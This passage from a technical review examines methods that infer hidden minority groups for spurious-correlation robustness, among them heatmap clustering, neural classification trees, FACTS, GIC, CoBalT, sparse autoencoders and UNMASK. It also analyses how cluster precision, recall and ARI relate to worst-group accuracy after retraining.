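A bigger problem is that groups can share a heatmap even when the network relies on the attribute. Suppose a network classifies birds only by their background, so it labels a waterbird on water a waterbird and a waterbird on land a landbird. If each heatmap explains the predicted class, as it appears to in ExMap's pseudocode, both heatmaps highlight the background and leave the bird blank. Finer details such as the texture of waves or trees may still separate them. The highlighted area differs more clearly when the network recognises some waterbirds on land by the bird itself. Clustering heatmaps therefore divides images by the kind of evidence the network used, which only partly matches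 the value of the attribute.

Location also fails to separate the core feature from the spurious attribute when both occupy the same pixels, as a digit's shape and colour do. The image's colour channels may preserve the difference, but only if the clustering keeps them separate. Delzer and Bender point out that maps from deeper layers can distinguish overlapping concepts better than pixel maps, although the deeper maps are hard for people to read.

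Conversely, images with the same evidence can have different heatmaps. For example, the heatmap for a bird on the left of a picture highlights different pixels from the heatmap for a bird on the right. Reducing the resolution makes the heatmaps more alike but removes detail. Chakraborty and colleagues found that their retrained model misclassified some pictures in which people or other birds appeared beside the bird being classified. It is unclear whether the heatmaps or the classifier caused these errors.

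### Heatmap clusters on small, skewed datasets

In a reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender directly measured what heatmap clusters contain. They used SpRAy, the procedure that inspired ExMap's clustering step, on nine versions of five datasets. In most versions, the rare group had ten of the 500 images in its class.

Each image in Squares, the simplest dataset, shows a small square on a plain background. The brightness of the square defines the class, and the brightness of the background is the spurious attribute. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, and the images differ in colour between hospitals. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading cue for the stage of development. The table shows some of the rare groups, with recall calculated from the other columns.

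| Rare group | True size | Cluster size | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares: bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA: not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | 30 | 20% | 60% |
| CelebA: smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 58% | 70% |
| Camelyon17: cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 82% | 90% |
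| Follicles: large, early stage | 125 | 92 | 76% | 56% |
| Follicles: small, later stage | 114 | 145 | 63% | 81% |

These figures are favourable because Delzer and Bender knew the spurious attribute and drew the clusters by hand. They could not obtain usable labels for four of the nine versions, including both in which the task was hair colour and the spurious attribute was gender.

Imprecise labels reduced the benefit of retraining. On Follicles, DFR with true group labels raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 82.7%. With labels from heatmaps, accuracy rose to 76.1%, a gain about a third as large.

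Very different settings may explain why the result on hair colour seems to contradict ExMap's 84.4% accuracy on CelebA. Chakraborty and colleagues had 182 blond men in their validation set and used a pretrained ResNet-50. Delzer and Bender had only ten images in each rare group and used a smaller network that started from random weights. ExMap's accuracy also doesn't prove that its clusters matched gender, since impure groups can work well for retraining.

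The study also gives little guidance on how to make the method work. Maps from a middle layer worked best for Squares, while maps from one of the last layers usually worked best for the other datasets. Interpretable heatmaps of faces often gave poor clusters, and some of the less interpretable maps of Squares gave excellent ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that success depends on whether maps are consistent within a group and different between groups. Embeddings have to meet the same condition, so heatmaps don't avoid the basic problem.

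### Errors

Neural classification trees (NCT), from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026), don't use a clustering algorithm. The method first trains a network for one to three epochs. Within each class, it labels the correctly classified examples "easy" and the others "hard". It then trains the network to predict these labels along with the class, so a task with two classes has four outputs. For a new image, the highest output gives both the class and the branch. The method can repeat the split, and it sets the depth using accuracy on its own branches, without group labels.

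Unlike Just Train Twice, which uses the errors only to choose training weights, NCT keeps its branches in the final model, so a user can see which branch an image went to. The hard branches have slightly larger classifiers because their examples are harder to tell apart.

The theory behind NCT uses the formula given earlier for the minority's share of the first network's errors, where ε is the probability that the network does not follow the spurious attribute. With an assumed ε of 0.02, the formula gives 72% for Waterbirds, 14 times the minority's share of the data. The paper's own results contradict this assumption. If ε were 0.02, the first network would classify only about 2% of minority images correctly, but its measured accuracy on the worst group was 18.6%. Setting ε to 0.186 reduces the minority's share of the errors to 19%. The true share could be higher, because the network may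 make fewer errors on the majority than this simple model implies.

The branches provide a more direct estimate. The second and third columns below give the reported shares after the first split. The last column is this report's own calculation, which applies those shares to the training set. It is a lower limit because it assumes that every majority example missing from its easy branch went to the hard branch of its class.

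| Hard group | Share of the group in the hard branch | Share of the rest of the class in the easy branch | Minimum precision of the hard branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 82.2% | 92.3% | 36% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74.4% | 89.5% | 27% |
| Blond men | 73.3% | 74.2% | 15% |
| Digit 8 | 71.4% | 86.4% | 6% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 47.3% | 99.7% | 99% |

Most of each rare group reaches the hard branch, but so do many other examples. For birds and blond men, the minimum precision is close to that of GEORGE's clusters on the loss component, which was at least 33%, 19% and 14% in every run. This is expected, since both methods sort a class by difficulty. The skin lesions differ because nearly every image with a coloured patch is easy to classify, so the hard branch contains almost none of these images.

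NCT nevertheless outperforms GEORGE's published results by a wide margin on two datasets. The first four rows of the table are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and metric | ERM | GEORGE | ExMap | NCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 92.5% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 0.0% | 76.4% | – | 72.9% |
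| ISIC, lesions without a patch, AUROC | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.924 |

The groups are similarly pure, so purity probably doesn't explain NCT's lead on Waterbirds and CelebA. Training also differs between the methods. With DFR in place of group DRO, embedding clusters reached 83.3% on CelebA, less than three points behind NCT. The NCT paper searched 50 to 100 combinations of settings per dataset, but took GEORGE's figures from earlier papers instead of tuning GEORGE with the same effort. NCT's gains also came with lower average accuracy, which was 88.4% on CelebA compared with GEORGE's 94.6%.

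### What if the model doesn't rely on the attribute?

Gradients, heatmaps and errors can all reduce the influence of pose or species, because they depend on how the model makes its predictions. For the same reason, they reveal a group only if it affects those predictions. In U-MNIST, the rare 8s hardly affect them, because no spurious cue makes the 8s difficult. NCT's first network already classified about 81% of the worst group correctly, and NCT's final accuracy was no better than ERM's. GEORGE's embedding clusters isolated the 8s with a precision above 54% in most runs and gave higher worst-group accuracy than NCT, because an 8 looks different from other digits whether or not the model gets it wrong.

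Gradients combine these two kinds of information. Differences in error push the groups apart, and when errors are equal, clustering gradients with k-means amounts to ordinary embedding clustering. A method that uses only errors has no embedding information to rely on, so it is especially vulnerable to memorisation, which is why NCT and Just Train Twice collect errors so early in training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* avoids the problem by measuring how a fully trained model responds to altered images. On Waterbirds, its gain came mostly from the two minority groups, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one or two points.

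Clustering heatmaps can fail even when the model relies strongly on the attribute. In Delzer and Bender's study, models trained on hair colour got around 40% of the worst group right before any correction, compared with 2% and 12% for the two versions of Squares, which fits the idea that heatmaps work best when reliance is strongest. But on one of the watermark datasets, worst-group accuracy was only 1%, and Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable clusters there either. Errors are misleading when the model relies on the core feature, as ERM does on MCOLOR.

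When several attributes are spurious, heatmaps can reveal a misleading attribute that causes no error. On UrbanCars, the model correctly classifies most images in which only the background is misleading, and their gradients shrink along with the majority's. A heatmap can still show that the background counted against the correct class if it keeps negative contributions. This may be why ExMap outperformed embedding clusters by much more on UrbanCars with both spurious attributes than on any dataset with one spurious attribute.

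## Can the embedding be changed so that the attribute forms clusters?

Gradients, heatmaps and errors all come from a network already trained in the usual way. Another option is to change the representation before grouping the examples. Three ways to do this are training the network to exaggerate the spurious attribute, using a second dataset to find it, and splitting the embedding into parts.

### Amplifying the correlation

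GEORGE's Waterbirds network was trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which happened to spread the examples apart along the loss component. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect deliberately. A heavily penalised network can only learn a simple rule, and if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the class, the network will base its rule on that attribute. This moves examples with different values of the attribute further apart relative to other variation in the embedding, which helps when that variation outweighs the attribute.

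FACTS trains a pretrained ResNet-50 with a low learning rate and a much larger weight penalty than usual. It samples all classes equally often, since the network might otherwise predict only the largest class. To set the penalty without group labels, it trains one model per candidate value and stops each at its highest training accuracy. It measures how much the predicted probability of the correct class varies within each class, and keeps the model with the highest variance. High variance means the model is confidently right on some images of a class and confidently wrong on others.

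The main test is NICO++, which has six classes, such as mammals and birds, and six contexts, such as rock and grass. Each class usually appears in its own context, so its images in the other five contexts form five minority groups. In the version with a 95% correlation between class and context, the penalised network's training accuracy was 23 points higher on images in the usual context than on the others. For an ordinary ERM network, the gap was 0.1 points.

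FACTS then fits a mixture model with 36 components to the validation images of each class. Every component j has a weight pⱼ, a Gaussian over the network's class scores b and a Gaussian over the image's CLIP embedding z. The fit maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ pⱼ · N(zᵢ | j) · N(bᵢ | j)^α,

where α sets the influence of the class scores and was 0.25 on NICO++. The scores keep together images that the network treats alike, and the CLIP embedding is meant to make each group visually coherent.

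For each true minority group, Yenamandra and colleagues used the cluster that matched it most closely and measured precision among the ten images that best fit that cluster. Domino, one of the baselines, fits a mixture model to CLIP embeddings and an ordinary model's predictions. Failure Directions trains a linear classifier to predict the model's errors in each class.

| Dataset | FACTS | Domino | Failure Directions |
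|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Choosing the best of many clusters inflates these scores. In the NICO++ test set, each minority group makes up a sixth of its class. If each of the 36 clusters were ten random images from the class, the best match would have an average precision of about 0.44. On Waterbirds, where half of each class is on the unusual background, it would be about 0.82. (These two figures are original calculations.) Domino scores below the random figure on NICO++, probably because it clusters all classes together. Some of FACTS's lead may therefore come from clustering each class separately.

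The ablations on NICO++ are better evidence for amplification. Replacing the penalised network's scores with those of an ordinary ERM network lowered precision from 0.62 to 0.36. Precision was 0.58 with the penalised network's scores alone and 0.38 with CLIP embeddings alone. On Waterbirds, precision also stayed fairly stable as the number of images increased from ten to 642, which could not happen with random clusters.

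Recall was much lower. On NICO++ with a 95% correlation, FACTS recovered an average of 34% of each minority group, compared with 15% for Domino. That may be enough to show a person what a group looks like, which is the method's purpose, but retraining on these clusters would leave out most of each minority group.

The biggest risk is that the penalty amplifies the core feature. Yenamandra and colleagues exclude this case by defining a spurious attribute as one that is easier to learn than the class, and they do not test what happens otherwise. On MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature, a penalised network would presumably rely on colour. The clusters with the lowest accuracy would then consist of mislabelled images. The rule for setting the penalty would not detect this, because a network that relies on colour also classifies most images correctly and the rest incorrectly, with high confidence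 in both cases. Someone inspecting the clusters could notice the mislabelled images and discard them, but automatic retraining would give them extra weight.

FACTS also assumes that no image has more than one spurious attribute, which rules out UrbanCars.

### Learning the attribute from a second dataset

GIC, the method from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, replaces clustering with a classifier that predicts the spurious attribute from the embedding. It needs a comparison dataset where the attribute relates to the class differently than in the training set. Lin and colleagues showed that this kind of outside information is necessary.

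Let ŝ be the classifier's guess and y the class. GIC minimises

H(y, ŝ) − γ · KL( P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŝ) ).

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low if the guess predicts the class well in the training set. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the guess predicts the class in the two datasets. The constant γ was 10 on the image datasets. GIC therefore favors a guess that predicts the class well in the training set but differently in the other dataset. A feature that always identifies the class correctly predicts it the same way in both datasets, so its divergence is zero and the second term does not favor it.

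Han and Zou mostly used the validation set as comparison data. Its usefulness depends on the dataset, as these percentages calculated from the group counts show:

| Share of images | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, among birds on water | 85.2% | 22.2% |
| Waterbirds, among birds on land | 1.6% | 22.2% |
| Blond people, among women | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Blond people, among men | 2.0% | 2.2% |

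If GIC predicted the attribute perfectly, the divergence would be 0.37 for background on Waterbirds but only 0.00016 for gender on CelebA, about 2,300 times smaller. The second term should therefore help a lot on Waterbirds and hardly at all on CelebA.

The results show the opposite pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining with groups inferred by ERM or by GIC. Subsampling cuts all groups to the same size, upsampling repeats examples from small groups, and mixup trains on blends of two images from different groups.

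| Retraining method | Waterbirds, ERM groups | Waterbirds, GIC groups | CelebA, ERM groups | CelebA, GIC groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 79.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | 83.8% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 89.4% |

GIC gained more on CelebA with all four methods, so the difference between the datasets can't be the main reason for its success there. Han and Zou suggest that without such a difference, GIC could learn either kind of feature but tends to learn the spurious one first. The embedding may also have helped, because on CelebA they used a pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, and gender already dominated pretrained embeddings in the BiT experiment.

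Han and Zou found, however, that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose as the group proportions of the comparison data moved further from those of the training set. With nearly identical proportions, GIC still outperformed ERM, but its results varied more between runs. Han and Zou also used GIC's first guesses to rebalance the comparison data and then trained GIC again. With subsampling, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 89.1%.

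Like a linear probe, GIC's classifier can find an attribute among much larger unrelated variation. But it has a single layer, so it can't learn an exclusive-or pattern. It can also confuse the attribute with features that often occur alongside it. On CelebA, 92% of its errors were classifying women, typically with short hair, as men. On Waterbirds, it often classified water scenes with many trees as land.

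The main results also relied on group labels to decide when to stop retraining. Without them, worst-group accuracy with mixup fell from 86.3% to 80.1% on Waterbirds and from 89.4% to 86.9% on CelebA.

GIC can create its own comparison data by oversampling images that an ERM model misclassified, but this again assumes that errors reveal the spurious attribute. If a real second dataset is used instead, more than the spurious correlation may change. For example, if a disease is more common at the second hospital, even a genuine but imperfect symptom will predict it differently there, and GIC could misclassify the symptom as a spurious attribute.

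### Splitting an embedding into parts

A more ambitious approach is to split the embedding into separate parts for attributes such as background, pose and species, then group the examples by one part at a time. Researchers call this split *disentanglement*. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee disentanglement.

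A simple case shows why. Suppose background and pose are independent within a class and each follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Define two new variables,

u =/√2 and v =/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. Any process that turns background and pose into images can be rewritten as one that turns u and v into the same images. The data therefore can't show which pair is real, even though u and v each mix background with pose. The theorem extends this to any set of independent variables with a joint density. For each set, infinitely many others fit the data equally well, and every variable in them depends on all the original ones.

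Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem places no restriction on how the images are generated. Disentanglement may still work if real images satisfy some restriction, and practical methods assume that they do. The objection therefore seems to rule out a general guarantee, but it seems weak against a method whose assumption fits the data.

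*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a method that assumes different concepts occupy different regions of an image. A network trained without labels divides each image into a few regions, such as a bird's body and the water around it, and computes a vector for each. CoBalT then matches each vector to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of concepts. An image can therefore belong to several clusters, one for the bird and another for the background, so images no longer have to be grouped by only one of the two.

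To train the classifier, CoBalT picks a concept at random, then a class within that concept, then an image. It picks class y with probability proportional to (1/n_y)^λ, where n_y is the number of images of that class that contain the concept. With λ = 1, it samples the rarer class more often than the common one. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, so if a concept matched water exactly, 85% of the images drawn for it would be landbirds, reversing the original correlation.

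CoBalT reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA when it chose checkpoints by its own inferred groups. Choosing them by average accuracy gave 90.6% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. On UrbanCars, Arefin and colleagues report 80.0% for CoBalT and 76.9% for SPARE, but the margins of error overlap. The gains were smaller on a set of ordinary photographs. When the researchers randomly swapped the photographs' backgrounds, accuracy was 80.1% with CoBalT and 79.2% with ERM.

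Like heatmaps, regions can't separate a digit's shape from its colour, and they capture gender poorly because gender affects the whole face. Arefin and colleagues think this is why CoBalT's advantage was smaller on Colored MNIST and CelebA.

Learned concepts can also miss important features. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a method that, when trained on dashboard camera footage, learned concepts that mostly captured the background and ignored red lights. This bias could help someone looking for spurious attributes, but not someone who treats the concepts as a complete description of the images.

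*Sparse autoencoders* instead assume that each example contains only a few of many possible features. They learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few of them. A group could then consist of all the images in a class that activate one feature, even if they don't form a cluster. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these features matched labelled objects and other parts of scenes better than k-means did on almost every measure. The embeddings came from DINOv3, a large network trained on images without labels.

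Someone still has to identify the spurious feature. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes gender information from a model that predicts professions from biographies, but it finds the relevant features using a probe trained on gender labels. The effect of removing features can also vary with the kind of autoencoder. In one experiment from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), removing features at a given layer raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 86.7% with one kind of autoencoder, but only to 79.4% with another.

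Results for a language model are mixed too. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 and a small number of human-labelled examples to find online comments in particular categories. Comments mentioning women or Christians were easy to find with a few hundred labels. Comments that readers had marked "disagree" were much harder to find. For these, sparse features raised a linear classifier's best accuracy from 81.0% to 83.0% and needed fewer labels, but a small neural network reached 85.8% on the ordinary embeddings with 250 labels.

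### Do larger pretrained models form better clusters?

Pretrained embeddings often contain the spurious attribute, but they don't necessarily cluster by it. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding the attribute with CLIP. The first reduces the embeddings with UMAP, then runs k-means with two clusters. The second describes the attribute in words, for example "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and assigns each image to the closer description. The table shows each method's accuracy at identifying the attribute in the group where it did worst.

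| CLIP model and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, k-means | 57.1% | 95.5% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-50, description | 68.1% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
| ViT-L/14, k-means | 17.9% | 62.4% | 13.3% |
| ViT-L/14, description | 72.0% | 97.1% | 85.3% |

ViT-L/14, the larger model, did slightly better than ResNet-50 with descriptions but worse with k-means on all three datasets. Its embeddings therefore contain the attribute, but something else separates the clusters, probably the animal in the case of MetaShift. The method seems to cluster both classes at once, and a perfect split into cats and dogs would score 0% on MetaShift because it would assign every cat to the usual background for cats.

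This is a hard test of clustering, because two clusters can capture little beyond the largest difference. Luo and colleagues used hundreds of CLIP clusters within each CelebA class and found that these clusters matched gender very well. Their full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift.

The choice of pretrained model also affects what the clusters capture. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found that DINOv2 mostly grouped a set of dog photographs by breed and CLIP by the dogs' gestures. This fits the earlier result that DINOv2's clusters on Waterbirds carried almost no information about the background.

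If the spurious attribute is known, it can be named instead of found by clustering. Jiang and colleagues used the groups from their descriptions to retrain only the text prompts of ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy was 86.5% on Waterbirds, 88.4% on CelebA and 93.8% on MetaShift, within about one point of group DRO with true labels on each dataset. A method based on clustering reached 67.7%, 86.5% and 89.4%.

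An embedding can also be made to depend on a written instruction. With *CIM-Embed* (2026), the same product photographs can form different clusters depending on which attribute the instruction names. In three examples with pictures of wheels, the clusters matched the true groups perfectly, but these examples were chosen as illustrations.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a network that predicts named concepts before it predicts the class. It finds groups of errors and explains them using these concepts, for example as a rare combination of concepts that the network recognised correctly. But it needs complete concept labels for the data, which can take more work than labelling one spurious attribute.

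### Shortcuts written as logical expressions

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a method for text classifiers that doesn't need anyone to name the attribute in advance. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short logical expressions in code, such as a test for whether one sentence contains "always" and another contains "never". A program can then check every example for the pattern, whether or not the matching examples form a cluster in the embedding or can be separated from the rest by a straight line.

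UNMASK uses a statistical test to keep only the patterns that predict a class in each of two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier relies on them. One language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated class falls by enough, UNMASK treats the pattern as a shortcut. It then groups examples by class and by whether the pattern is present.

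The rewriting step addresses the main weakness of FACTS. A core feature should pass the statistical test but not the rewriting test, because the rewritten text must keep the same correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict the label because they express the reviewer's opinion. None of the 13 patterns they could test counted as a shortcut. Language models supply the missing assumption about what defines the task by judging whether an edit changes the correct label. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

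They also trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including known shortcuts based on shared words and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither model relied on this pattern, so a strong correlation in the dataset doesn't prove that a model uses it.

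The best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words. RoBERTa improved from 74.5% to 78.6%. DFR was no better than ERM on this task.

On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments, DFR worked best. It raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT had earlier reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The patterns covered six of the eight identities that define the true groups, but missed "male" and "female".

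Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether the language model's patterns were worth using by replacing them with single words that predict the class and applying the same statistical test. This lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy with DFR by 3.7 points, to 68.2%. With a different retraining method, however, a simple list of predictive words did better than UNMASK, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short expression can test, so it misses shortcuts such as topic or writing style, which an embedding may still contain. When an example contains several suspected patterns, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect of one pattern may partly be due to another.

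## How accurate must the clusters be, and can failure be detected without group labels?

Every method so far passes its clusters to a retraining step, and these clusters almost never match the true groups exactly. The effect of the errors depends on which examples are in the wrong cluster and how the retraining step uses the clusters. Bad clusters are also hard to detect without group labels, especially when the spurious attribute is entangled.

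### How impurity dilutes the training signal

Let π be a cluster's precision, the share of its examples that belong to the minority group. The cluster's average loss is

L = π L(minority) + (1 − π) L(majority),

where both losses are averages over members of the cluster. Suppose the minority has a loss of 2.0, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 14%. The majority examples in the cluster may be easy, with a loss of 0.1, or hard, with a loss of 1.0. The three precisions below are those that Sohoni and colleagues report for landbirds on water (0.33) and for blond men with the loss component (0.14) and with BiT (0.93).

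| Precision | Cluster loss, easy majority | Minority's share of that loss | Cluster loss, hard majority | Minority's share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.37 | 77% | 1.14 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 0.73 | 91% | 1.33 | 50% |
| 0.93 | 1.87 | over 99% | 1.93 | 96% |

Easy majority examples hardly affect the gradient, but they lower the cluster's average loss, so group DRO may not upweight the cluster. If another cluster has a loss of 0.5, group DRO will give that one more weight unless π is above (0.5 − 0.1)/(2.0 − 0.1) = 21%. Hard majority examples keep the cluster's loss high, so group DRO upweights it, but at a precision of 0.14 three-quarters of the loss comes from the majority. GEORGE's loss-component clusters have this second problem because they group hard examples together.

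High accuracy on an impure cluster also guarantees little about the minority group. The model's error rate on the cluster's minority examples can be as high as its error rate on the whole cluster divided by the precision π. If the model is 90% accurate on the cluster, its accuracy on those examples could be as low as 29% at a precision of 0.14, 70% at 0.33 and 89% at 0.93. The cluster result guarantees no minimum accuracy on minority examples outside the cluster. With the reported recalls of 0.88, 0.93 and 0.68, the guaranteed accuracy on the whole minority group is therefore only 25%, 65% and 61%.

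By that measure, the BiT cluster is no better than the one for landbirds on water. But a model retrained on BiT's clusters reached 87.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. If the cluster's recall is the same on test images, the model must have classified at least 60% of the missed men correctly, even if it got every man in the cluster right. Low recall does little harm when the model can classify the missed examples correctly anyway.

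### Better agreement with the true groups can go with lower accuracy

In GRASP's tests on Waterbirds, the inferred groups that agreed best with the true groups did not produce the best model. Zeng and colleagues retrained with group DRO on each set of inferred groups. They first chose all settings without group labels, then repeated the experiment and chose the settings using the true groups in the validation set.

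| Source of groups | ARI, no labels | Worst-group accuracy, no labels | ARI, labelled validation set | Worst-group accuracy, labelled validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 0.01 | 69.2% | 0.01 | 69.3% |
| GEORGE | 0.28 | 75.2% | 0.32 | 80.5% |
| GRASP | 0.75 | 68.5% | 0.81 | 72.7% |
| True groups | 1 | 86.7% | 1 | 86.7% |

EIIL's groups, which match the true ones no better than chance, did as well as GRASP's in the first experiment. The results have no margins of error, and GEORGE's lead over GRASP amounts to 43 of the 642 test images in the worst group. The final classifier was a logistic regression on fixed features, so the methods might rank differently with a full network.

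Part of the explanation may be that the ARI measures the wrong thing. It counts pairs of examples, and in 90% of the pairs of waterbirds in the training set, both birds are on water. The ARI therefore depends mostly on whether a method keeps that large group in one cluster. The table shows three ways of clustering the 1,057 waterbirds on water and the 56 on land, with the ARI calculated for waterbirds only.

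| Clustering | Precision for land | Recall for land | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the land images in one cluster, everything else in another | 100% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 51 land and 217 water images in one cluster, everything else in another | 19% | 91% | 0.18 |
| All land images in one cluster, the water images cut into four equal parts | 100% | 100% | 0.06 |

The last clustering has by far the lowest ARI, but group DRO could work almost as well with it as with the true groups. GEORGE produces extra clusters by design, so some of its low ARI may come from harmless splits like these. Precision and recall for the minority groups would show whether it does, but Zeng and colleagues did not report them.

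Choosing settings with true group labels on the validation set raised worst-group accuracy by 5.3 points for GEORGE and 4.2 for GRASP, so choosing them without labels hurts both methods. But the gap between the methods grew slightly, so the choice of settings doesn't explain GEORGE's lead.

Another possibility is that some inaccurate groups help because they give extra weight to hard examples. Zeng and colleagues suggest this to explain why GRASP outperformed true groups on two other datasets, but they did not test it. The result on the synthetic data is very weak evidence, because GRASP scored 80.0% and true groups 73.3%, and all the scores are multiples of 1/15, so the difference is probably a single test example. GRASP may also have discarded some waterbirds on land as outliers, but this is also untested.

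The other real datasets don't show a consistent pattern either. On CivilComments, GRASP beat GEORGE on both ARI and worst-group accuracy (68.0% against 59.0%). On COMPAS, groups with an ARI of 0.20, 0.55 and 1 (the true groups) gave worst-group accuracies of 44.2%, 47.4% and 46.3%. ERM reached 47.1%, more than the true groups did, so better clusters could hardly have helped there.

There is some evidence that recall matters. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that recall of minority examples and worst-group accuracy rose together:

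| Method | Recall of minority examples | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.3% |

ERM, which applies no correction, scored 80.8%, better than two of the four methods. However, only EIIL and GEORGE share a retraining method, and the difference between them seems to depend on three of 26 frogs. The BiT result on CelebA suggests the opposite, with high precision and only moderate recall. I don't think the evidence supports a general rule that precision or recall matters more.

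### The same groups can give different results

Yang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of retraining methods, because they used the same SPARE groups for all three. The dataset was Waterbirds.

| Retraining method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, as in Just Train Twice | 86.2% ± 3.6 | 92.0% |
| Group DRO | 87.6% ± 0.8 | 89.4% |
| SPARE's sampling | 91.6% ± 0.8 | 96.2% |

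SPARE's sampling beat group DRO by four points on the worst group and nearly seven on average. Switching from GEORGE's groups to SPARE's improved group DRO by about as much on the worst group, so the retraining method mattered about as much as the groups. The comparison reflects each method's tuning as well as its objective, and the labels used to pick SPARE's clustering epoch helped all three.

The difference is much larger on CelebA, where GEORGE scored 53.7% with group DRO and 83.3% with DFR, but this comparison is far less controlled. Chakraborty and colleagues took the first figure from earlier work and ran only the second themselves. Besides the changes to the clustering described earlier, they clustered validation images instead of training images, and their ERM network had a weight penalty a thousand times smaller than that of the network used to produce GEORGE's clusters. They also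 averaged the last layer over 20 balanced samples.

With true group labels, their table lists 86.9% for DFR and 88.9% for group DRO, so DFR isn't simply the stronger method. Either the new clusters were much better, or DFR is less affected by bad ones.

There is good reason to suspect the latter, because DFR balances the pseudo-groups. If both classes have the same number of pseudo-groups, blond people go from 15% of the data to half, whatever the clusters contain. Idrissi and colleagues got 82.9% with class balancing alone, although they tuned the settings on group labels. Running DFR on random clusters would show how much GEORGE's clusters contributed to the 83.3%, but Chakraborty and colleagues did not report such a run.

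### Why the silhouette score chose the wrong embedding

GEORGE's silhouette score would have ruled out BiT on CelebA, although BiT's clusters matched gender far better than those from the ERM network.

The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. Suppose two groups lie ten standard deviations apart in one direction, and examples within each group vary equally in 100 directions. The groups are perfectly separable, but two examples from the same group are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 standard deviations apart, and two from different groups are √(200 + 100) ≈ 17.3 apart. The silhouette score is then about (17.3 − 14.1)/17.3 = 0.18. With 2,048 directions, it would be about 0.01.

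By contrast, points spread evenly in one dimension can still score 0.63. GEORGE's one-dimensional loss component therefore had a large advantage over BiT's embedding, regardless of what the clusters contained. The effect is smaller in real embeddings, which vary much more in some directions than in others, but scores from embeddings with such different numbers of dimensions are not comparable.

The score works better for choosing settings within one embedding. Zeng and colleagues used it to set the clustering parameters in their label-free experiment. Setting them with group labels instead raised GRASP's ARI on Waterbirds only from 0.75 to 0.81 and left it unchanged on COMPAS. GEORGE's ARI on CivilComments rose more, from 0.14 to 0.22. But even within one embedding, a clean split by species would score as well as one by background.

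### Accuracy on the worst cluster

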